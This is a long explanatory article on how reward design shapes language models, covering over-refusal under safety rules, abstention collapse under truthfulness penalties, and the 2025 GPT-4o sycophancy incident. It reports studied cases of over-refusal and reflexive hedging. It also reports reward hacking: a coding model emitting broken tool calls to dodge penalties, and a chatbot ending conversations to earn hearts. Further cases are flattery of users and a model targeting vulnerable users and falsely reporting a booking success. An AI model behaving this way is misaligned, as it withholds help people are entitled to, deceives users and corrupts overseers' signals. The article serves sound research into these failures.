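The rules cut over-refusal by about four-fifths compared with the human data, but they also made the policy somewhat less safe. The safety gap looks larger on 790 unsafe prompts from a public collection of chats, where Mu and colleagues found disallowed content in 4.0% of the rule-trained policy's replies and 0.2% of the human-data policy's. They mainly compare the policies by F1 score, a kind of average that treats an unsafe reply and an unnecessary refusal as equally bad. The rules score higher, 97.1 to 91.7. A developer who thinks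 unsafe replies are much worse than unnecessary refusals might still choose the human data.

The method also depends heavily on the grader. With the smallest graders, the trained policy mostly learned to refuse, and with larger graders it refused fewer acceptable requests. On a hand-labelled set of propositions, the largest grader was right about 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%. Scoring safety-related prompts by the rules alone, without the helpfulness score, also raised over-refusal slightly. This was a much milder version of what happened to Kundu and colleagues' policy, probably because the rules themselves penalise refusing an acceptable request.

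### Grading the reply instead of the request

Under both Anthropic's 2022 data and OpenAI's rules, what counts as a good reply depends, in effect or explicitly, on the type of prompt. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this is brittle when a question could come from an honest person or a dangerous one. They asked OpenAI's refusal-trained o3 model for the electrical details needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. The model answered in full when the question was worded as a technical problem, but gave a one-line refusal when the same question was worded more suspiciously.

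Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the final reply with two reward models and multiplies the results:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for a reply that fully complies with the content policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for borderline content. The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering something safe and useful. Multiplying the two scores is a graded form of gating, which developers also use in mathematics to reward brevity only when the answer is correct.

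To see how this differs from a sum, take a user who asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry. The scores here are invented, and the sum gives both components a weight of 1:

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Complete instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| An overview with somewhat too much detail | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
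| Declines to give the method, explains how owners can protect their cars | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Both formulas score the last reply highest, but they differ when the policy hasn't yet learned to write it. In a group containing only the first three replies, the sum gives the bare refusal and the complete instructions an advantage of +0.03 each and the clumsy overview −0.07, so training moves the policy towards the two extremes. The product gives the overview +0.13 and the other two −0.07 each. Raising the weight on safety in the sum would stop it from rewarding the complete instructions, but it would also widen the refusal's lead over the overview.

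The same table shows a weakness in the product, because a reply that is 60% of the way to a severe violation earns more than a harmless refusal. The formula is safe only if the policy also samples replies like the last one in the table, which score much higher than the overview. To prepare for this, OpenAI uses supervised training before reinforcement learning to teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with reasons and alternatives.

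When every reply to a prompt is safe, $s$ is 1, the product is $h$, and the sum is $h + 1$. The product and the sum then give the same advantages, so the choice of formula makes no difference on ordinary questions unless the safety grader marks some answers down.

### Results against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in safety training, one with refusals and one with safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many ways besides safety training. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related messages from ChatGPT users. One model sorted the messages into harmless, dual-use and malicious, and another graded the replies.

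In the controlled pair, safe completions made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts, and by more than a point on a four-point scale on malicious ones. The scale nearly guarantees a rise of that size, because a bare refusal gets 1, general advice about safety gets 2, and a suitable alternative gets 3. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

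The human ratings are better evidence, because the reviewers didn't know OpenAI's policy and used their own judgment of what was safe. On 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, three to five people compared each pair of replies:

| | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies judged safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons judged more helpful | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

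GPT-5's remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of its unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results support the method as a whole but give little evidence about the formula. The controlled experiment changed the supervised examples along with the reward, so the better examples could account for much of the gain. Yuan and colleagues also don't report a run in which the two scores were added instead of multiplied.

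### Fewer refusals, and possibly vaguer answers

In Anthropic's own tests, its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview refused 0.06% of benign requests, compared with 0.41% and 0.71% for two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. These rates come from *Section 8*, a third party's condensed version of part of the Mythos Preview system card (the safety report published with a model). They can't be compared with OpenAI's 15.3% from 2024, which comes from a different and probably harder set of prompts.

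A low refusal rate on benign prompts can partly reflect a general readiness to comply. The same document reports that Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that violated Anthropic's rules, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Almost all of the difference came from questions about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time.

In tests on cybersecurity tasks in Anthropic's coding tool, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones, according to the newer model's system card.

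A model's own refusals are only part of what users encounter, because Anthropic also runs separate classifiers that can block a request regardless of how the model would have answered. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that it has chosen a wider safety margin on cybersecurity and that the classifiers will still block some benign uses. They block benign uses less often than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but more often than Claude Opus 5's.

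A deeper problem with using refusal rates to measure progress is that a policy can stop refusing without starting to answer. Mu and colleagues count any reply to an acceptable request as a success if it isn't a refusal, so a vague paragraph passes. Developers who train against such a count, or use it to choose between models, may replace stock refusals with stock generalities, which are harder to detect.

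OpenAI's four-point helpfulness scale does better, because it gives 3 to a partial answer and 4 to a full one. But Yuan and colleagues average helpfulness only over replies that the grader judged safe. If o3 fully answered a dual-use question and the grader judged the answer unsafe, it didn't count toward o3's average. A partial answer from GPT-5 to the same question counted as a 3 if the grader judged it safe. GPT-5's average on dual-use prompts can therefore be higher than o3's even if some people with good reasons for asking learn less from GPT-5.

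The human reviewers' comparisons don't have this problem, because reviewers compared the two replies whether or not either was safe. They found GPT-5 more helpful far more often, which is fairly strong evidence that its replies didn't become vaguer in general. It is weaker evidence about replies to specialists, because the prompts mixed harmless, dual-use and malicious requests, and a general reviewer may not notice that a reply lacks a detail an expert needed.

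*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes adjusting a model's internal activations as it writes, so that it still declines the same requests but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This avoids turning refusals into partial answers, but it doesn't reduce the model's existing over-refusals.

In the pyrotechnics example, GPT-5 declined to give the electrical values and suggested the manufacturer's data sheet, the relevant safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. A licensed technician who asked the neutrally worded question would have got the numbers from o3. OpenAI may well be right to accept that loss, but neither a refusal rate nor the average helpfulness of safe replies measures it.

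## Truthfulness rewards and the pull towards hedging

The stock refusals in Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiments scored well because an empty reply contains nothing harmful, and it contains nothing false either. Developers who want a truthful model often add a penalty for false claims, or a bonus for admitting uncertainty, to the reward for correct answers. If the penalty or bonus is too large, the model learns to answer "I don't know" to questions it could have got right.

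### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $w$ and abstaining earns 0. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - (1-p)w$ on average. That is more than zero only when

$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

The confidence threshold for answering is 0.5 when the penalty for a wrong answer is $w = 1$, and 0.75 when $w = 3$. A bonus $b$ for abstaining raises the threshold to $(b+w)/(1+w)$, so with $w = 1$, a bonus of 0.5 raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, the same effect as tripling the penalty. C. K. Chow published the underlying rule in 1970.

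A model that followed this rule could abstain often without being degenerate. If a wrong answer really does three times as much harm as a right one does good, "I don't know" is the best reply to a question the model would get right 70% of the time. Hedging becomes degenerate when the model also abstains on questions it should answer under the rule.

Even a small reward for abstaining can lead a model to abstain on nearly every task. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a coding model that earned 1 for passing the tests, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for anything else, so abstaining had the higher expected reward only when the chance of passing was below 10%. After training, the model abstained on 97.5% of the validation tasks and on all 400 tasks of a public coding benchmark. The reward rule can't explain this unless the model had less than a 10% chance of passing on nearly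 every task.

### Paying separately for right, wrong and abstaining

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the three-way reward on factual questions. They trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with GRPO on the question-answering benchmark CRAG, and used a language model to judge the answers. Their main reward gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one. They compared it with a reward that treated abstaining as a wrong answer, and then varied the reward for abstaining.

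These are the results for the Llama model on CRAG when it could also read retrieved documents:

| Pay for right / abstaining / wrong | Bar | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| 1 / −1 / −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| 1 / −0.5 / −1 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 1 / 0.5 / −1 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
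| 1 / 0 / −1, rule-based checker | 0.5 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 increased abstention by about 24 points and reduced correct answers by fewer than 4, so most of the extra abstentions replaced errors. Raising it again to 0.5 increased abstention by about 10 points, 6 of which replaced correct answers. This is roughly what the rule predicts for questions the model gets right between half and three-quarters of the time, although these are separate training runs and some of the difference could be chance.

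Wei and colleagues conclude that the best reward for abstaining is zero. Their evidence is partly circular, because they rank the runs by right answers minus wrong ones, which is also the training reward for the run that gave abstentions zero. If the ranking gave abstentions half a point, the run trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining would come out ahead, by 51.6 to 49.2.

In the last row of the table, Wei and colleagues kept the same rewards but replaced the language model judge with a simple rule-based checker, and the policy collapsed to abstaining on nearly every question. They attribute this to the language model's better handling of partly correct answers. A strict checker probably also marks some right answers wrong because of their wording. The $p$ in the rule is the chance of being *marked* right, so a strict checker can push it below the threshold for answering, even on questions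 the model knows.

### How abstaining spreads to easy questions

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns $-w$, and abstaining earns 0. When $w = 1$, a policy that answers every question and is right 40% of the time averages −0.2, while one that never answers averages 0. If training moves the policy from the first behavior to the second, average reward rises throughout. Abstaining only on hard questions would earn more, but the same parameters affect abstention on all questions, so an update that discourages answering hard questions can also discourage answering easy ones.

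*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) explains why the policy has trouble recovering once it rarely answers. Most groups then contain only abstentions, so the reward has little effect. The KL penalty doesn't help much, because its pull towards the reference policy and the reward's push are both multiplied by $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts.

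They tested this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a mixture of trivia questions on which answering everything loses points. Within ten updates, the model's median probability of answering, across 500 held-out questions from the easy part of the mixture, fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94–97% of them right. When they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates, stayed near zero for about 6,000 more and then partly recovered. The researchers designed the mixture to meet their conditions for collapse, and the model could abstain only through its first word, so these runs don't show how common the problem is.

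The main warning sign is an average accuracy on the training questions that is below the bar. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used a model that got 70.1% of grade-school mathematics problems right, so they predicted collapse for any penalty above about 2.3, where the bar passes 70.1%. With a penalty of about 9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of problems, but with a penalty of about 2.9 it kept answering, contrary to the prediction. On a separate logic task, they found that a run slightly past the limit can avoid collapse if the model's accuracy improves quickly enough, which may also explain the result at 2.9.

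Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tried a range of penalties on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Bar | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Almost never abstained, about 15% wrong |
| 1, 2 or 5 | 0.5–0.83 | Abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, under 2% wrong |
| 10 | 0.91 | Abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but only 10% by step 300 |
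| 20 | 0.95 | Abstained on everything |

At step 80, the run with a penalty of 10 looked like it had collapsed. The researchers attribute this to the model learning its limits, and its later recovery supports their explanation.

The size of the penalty may matter less under standard GRPO, which divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four with three abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. If that one answer were right, it would get +1.73. Che and colleagues point out that when answers are this rare, the effective threshold for answering is a 0.5 probability of being right, whatever the penalty.

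Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO without the normalising division, which may be one reason their penalties had such clear effects. By contrast, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, retrained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining. The share of questions answered moved by less than 5 points in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the ninth, the model answered more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher. Normalisation can't fully explain these results, because Wei and colleagues' runs also used it and did respond to the abstention reward.

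### Long answers that say less

In long-form writing, a model can hedge by leaving things out. Graders typically split a response into claims, check each one against retrieved documents, and reward the share that the documents support. A biography with 16 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.8, while one with only two claims, both supported, scores 1.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this was a common failure in its experiments. The model reduced its errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. The researchers tried two extra rewards to counter it:

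- **Comparison with the original model.** A language model judged whether the new answer was more informative than the untrained model's answer. This didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge kept preferring the short answers because the original model's long ones contained so many errors.
- **Number of claims.** The reward was the number of claims divided by the number in the original model's answer. It came at a significant cost to accuracy, with the lowest scores on three factuality benchmarks.

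*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) puts a term for detail into the reward from the start. For a response with $T$ claims, of which $F$ are true, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, q$$

where $q$ is 1 if a judge prefers the response to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. Leaving $q$ aside, the 20-claim biography gets 0.76 from the first term, and a safer one with five claims, all true, gets 0.83. With $\lambda = 0.1$ (an invented value), the detail term lifts the totals to 1.05 and 1.01, and the longer biography wins.

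A model can also score well by adding true but irrelevant claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) retested several methods, including a reward based on the numbers of true and total claims. It found that this reward gave irrelevant true claims as much credit as relevant ones, because the relevance term contributed very little. For every method that produced long responses, about two-fifths of those responses contained such filler. Some developers therefore also discourage length. For example, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds to its factuality reward a penalty for excessively long or redundant answers.

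### The pressure to sound certain

Most other parts of a model's training discourage hedging. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0, then $w$, $b$ and the bar are all zero, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They reviewed the benchmarks behind popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

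Instructions in the prompt do little to make models abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that they could abstain and stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which went as high as 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time.

Reward models trained on human preferences also penalize expressions of uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of confidence 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The human annotators showed no preference for confident wording but were biased against hedges.

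*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that this bias persists, with every reward model it tested preferring a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. The models' accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged. The paper reduced the bias by finding a direction in the models' internal activations that captures hedging and correcting for it. The corrected models favoured hedged answers more, by an amount that varied with the model's actual uncertainty. This variation matters because favouring hedging everywhere would also be a bias.

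In the formula, a preference model's penalty for abstaining acts as a negative bonus. If it takes 0.5 off the score of "I don't know" and $w = 1$, the bar falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A developer who combines a preference score with a truthfulness reward therefore needs to measure how the preference model scores abstentions to know where the bar is.

### Telling a reflex from justified doubt

The most direct way to test whether a model abstains by reflex is to make it answer the questions it declined, as Che and colleagues did, and see whether it gets most of them right. Another is to test it on a subject outside its training. Wei and colleagues gave grade-school mathematics problems to models trained on factual questions. Before that training, the model got 83% right. The model trained with R-Tuning, an older method that fine-tunes on examples labelling unfamiliar questions "I don't know", abstained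 on 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right. The model trained with TruthRL abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

Overall error rates are a poor guide, because a model can lower them by declining questions at random. Zhang and colleagues compare the trained model with the same model before abstention training. They let the earlier model answer every question, then withhold its least confident answers until both models answer the same share. If abstention training teaches the model to recognise its limits better than filtering by confidence does, a larger share of the questions it declines should be ones it would have got wrong.

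On average, the original model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined, so most of its abstentions were justified. But the best filter, which samples several answers and measures how much they agree in meaning, did just as well, at 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, uses a cruder rule for hedge words inside an answer. It sets a limit on phrases such as "possibly" or "appears to be" that rises with the caption's length, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each phrase over the limit. Five extra phrases therefore cut the reward by almost 40%. This discourages habitual hedging, but it also penalises justified hedging, as in a caption of a blurred photograph where most of the details are uncertain.

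### Changing the pay, or taking abstention out of training

Some corrections keep the three-way reward but change its size or timing. *TIAR* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining with the group's success rate, from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. Answering and abstaining still have the same expected reward only when half the attempts succeed, so the threshold for answering stays at 0.5, but the incentive to choose the better option is stronger on either side of it. *KARL* (2026) trains in two stages to avoid what it calls the "abstention trap". The model first explores what it can answer, then learns to replace wrong answers with abstentions.

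Bottman and Oblomkov similarly suggest rewarding risky attempts generously until the model improves, then reducing the reward. In their logic task, the model could collect a guaranteed reward for an unchecked claim or risk an answer that had to pass a checker to earn its reward. Models trained on the higher reward first still gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time after the reduction, while models trained on the lower reward from the start fell to 4–15%. They haven't tried this schedule on "I don't know" responses.

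Che and colleagues instead remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports its confidence $c$, and the developer chooses the bar afterwards. With $Y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = \alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

The squared term is smallest on average when the model reports its true chance of being right. On its own, it would create another degenerate policy, in which the model gains by getting hard questions reliably wrong. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% averages a reward of 0.79, but one that is right only 5% of the time and reports 5% averages 0.95. With $\alpha = 2$ the averages become 1.39 and 1.05, and the incentive disappears. In the paper's tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

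Zhang and colleagues train the model only for correct answers, then fit a small classifier on its activations to withhold answers below a chosen confidence. At the same answer rates, this method's error rate averaged 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's. The gain came from the one reasoning model they tested, and TruthRL did slightly better on the other two.

Mohamadi and colleagues found the opposite on competition mathematics problems. Models trained with a penalty scored higher than a model that stated its confidence in words and abstained below a threshold, especially when errors were penalized heavily. The results may differ because Che and colleagues also read confidence from the model's activations. Still, an outside threshold is practical because a developer can lower it without retraining the model if it abstains too often.

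## GPT-4o in April 2025: a new reward weakens an old one

The public never used the research models that learned to hedge. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have corrected them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), traces the behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

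### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day. OpenAI writes that the new model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

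Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, because that was the quickest way to reduce the effect. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback removed the most sycophantic version, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the previous version, a March update known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept GG to preserve the update's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

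### How an added reward can reverse a ranking

OpenAI trains its chat models on many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update changed the use of feedback, the memory feature and the freshness of the training data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. It doesn't say what the primary signal measures.

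Adding new reward components can weaken an old one even if its weight stays the same. In an invented example, a user plans to put her savings into a friend's café and asks the assistant what it thinks. A candid reply explains the risks, while a flattering one praises her courage. The primary reward has a weight of 1 and gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Two new rewards, each with a weight of 0.4, are then added. A thumbs reward gives the replies 0.3 and 0.7, and a reward for personal warmth gives them 0.4 and 0.6.

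| Rewards in the sum | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Candid reply's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Primary and thumbs | 0.92 | 0.88 | +0.04 |
| Primary and warmth | 0.96 | 0.84 | +0.12 |
| All three | 1.08 | 1.12 | −0.04 |

The primary reward still favours the candid reply by 0.2, but its share of the total weight has fallen from 100% to 56%. The two additions together favour the flattering reply by 0.24, so the flattering reply now scores higher. A team that tested each addition separately would find the candid reply ahead both times. The only warning would be its smaller lead, which a test that records only the winner would miss.

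Diluting the old component does no harm when the new one ranks replies the same way. Raising the primary weight above 1.2 would also restore the right order here, but a prompt where users' ratings favour flattery more strongly would need a higher weight. A component's share of the total weight is only a rough guide to its influence, because a component whose scores vary widely has more influence than its share suggests.

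The other changes in the update may have affected GPT-4o's answers without acting through the rewards. Memory, for example, adds facts about the user to the model's context when it answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models and found that, without further training, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

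### How firm the diagnosis is

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and writes that the changes "may have played a part". It published neither the reward weights nor an *ablation*, an experiment that retrains the model without one of the changes to see whether the behaviour goes away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, are more definite. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the update's components and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This account agrees with OpenAI's post but adds no numbers.

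If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain why GG, the March version, was already sycophantic. User ratings may have influenced earlier models in another form, since OpenAI describes thumbs ratings in its first statement as one of the ways it teaches its models. The idea that the new reward diluted the old one is plausible and fits what other companies have measured, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how much of the April behaviour it explains.

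### Why the review passed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and a small A/B test, which compared the reactions of users who received the new version with those of other users. Both generally looked good. OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no deployment test measured sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

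The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI says its A/B tests collect measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings should do well on these measures even if its advice has not improved. Anthropic's 2022 scores had the same weakness, but its researchers had also read the replies.

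Some expert testers at OpenAI noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users in the test liked it. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but OpenAI would still have had a more specific warning than testers' sense that the model felt off.

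### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced several changes to its process:

- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.
- Spot checks and interactive testing count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates will go through an extra "alpha" phase with users who volunteer to give feedback.
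- Sycophancy evaluations become part of the deployment process, alongside better offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- OpenAI will test more thoroughly whether models follow its Model Spec, the document that describes how they should behave.
- It will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI also changed the rewards. For GPT-5, released that August, graders scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy, and OpenAI used the score as a reward signal in training. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The card doesn't make clear whether the same grader was used in both training and testing. If it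 was, some of the improvement could be specific to that grader. The sycophancy score is also another term in the combined reward, so it can dilute the other signals.

OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That may help, depending on how satisfaction is measured. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users of the sycophantic version in the April A/B test were more likely to come back daily, so training on return visits could have rewarded the same behaviour.

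### Meta's test with heart reactions

OpenAI didn't publish a controlled comparison, but Meta did. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on a "love" reward. This reward came from a model that predicted whether a user of Meta's chatbot would leave a heart on a reply, which users do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers kept the helpfulness weight at 0.7 and the safety weight at 0.3, then tested all three versions on live users.

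| Weight on love | Helpfulness's share of total weight | Change in helpfulness score | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 64% | −4% | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 54% | −16% | +28% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness fell although its weight stayed the same. Han and colleagues attribute this to a limited optimisation budget, so training the model to earn hearts leaves less room to improve anything else. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, so one reward can weaken another even when their scores are never added for a single reply. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions trained on the love reward.

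The "bye" column shows how the model exploited the signal. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At the highest weight, the model began ending conversations for no reason and repeatedly said goodbye to one user who typed gibberish. This version won the live test by the widest margin, so a team choosing by heart reactions alone would have released it.

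Han and colleagues had chosen hearts over thumbs partly because hearts correlated better with whether people were still using the chatbot in their second week. That link to long-term use didn't protect the signal from gaming. Their fix was to try several weights and stop before the behaviour became visible. They also suggest gating, which would give the love reward only when the helpfulness score is high. Gating should let the chatbot say goodbye when the user expects it to, but they haven't tested this.

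### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

OpenAI's explanation assumes that user ratings reward agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of human preference judgments. Using a larger reward model doesn't seem to remove the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared public reward models across a roughly tenfold range of sizes and found that they favored agreement on a similar share of prompts.

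Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker and more uneven preference for agreeable replies. They compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's 2022 data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own prompts, and 1.5 in a dataset from paid annotators in five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right, so agreeing wasn't sycophantic.

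But when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, against 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in the five-country data. Of the three groups, Arena voters are the most like ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People rating a reply to their own questionable account of a quarrel seem to favor agreement far more than paid annotators do, so a reward built from user ratings is riskier than it looks from the overall averages.

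### Harm that a sycophancy test can miss

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open models on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a harmful urge, such as wanting to take drugs, and some rated replies highly for encouraging it. When only 2% of users gave such ratings, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks didn't change.

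Making safety data up to three-quarters of the training mixture barely reduced the harmful replies but improved the benchmark scores. In another setting, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter out harmful conversations, the lying stopped, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often real users would reward it. It does show that sycophancy tests like those OpenAI has since adopted could miss a model that flatters only the people most susceptible to flattery.

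Not everybody draws such a gloomy lesson from user feedback. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. In Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company's developers argue that real users are harder to fool than simulated tests because they are trying to get something done. They still found two exploits:

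- The training pipeline discarded replies with invalid tool calls (requests to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to produce a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a penalty. The developers began counting these calls as failures.
- Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it paid no penalty for code it didn't write. The developers noticed through monitoring and changed the reward.

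Their argument is stronger for code than for advice, because a programmer usually learns soon whether an edit works, while someone whose business plan ChatGPT praised may not learn for a year whether the plan was good.

### The goblins

A year after the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI described a milder case in which a reward changed behaviour far outside the setting it was meant for. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had started to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After users complained that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

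The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators found it concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Responses with that setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

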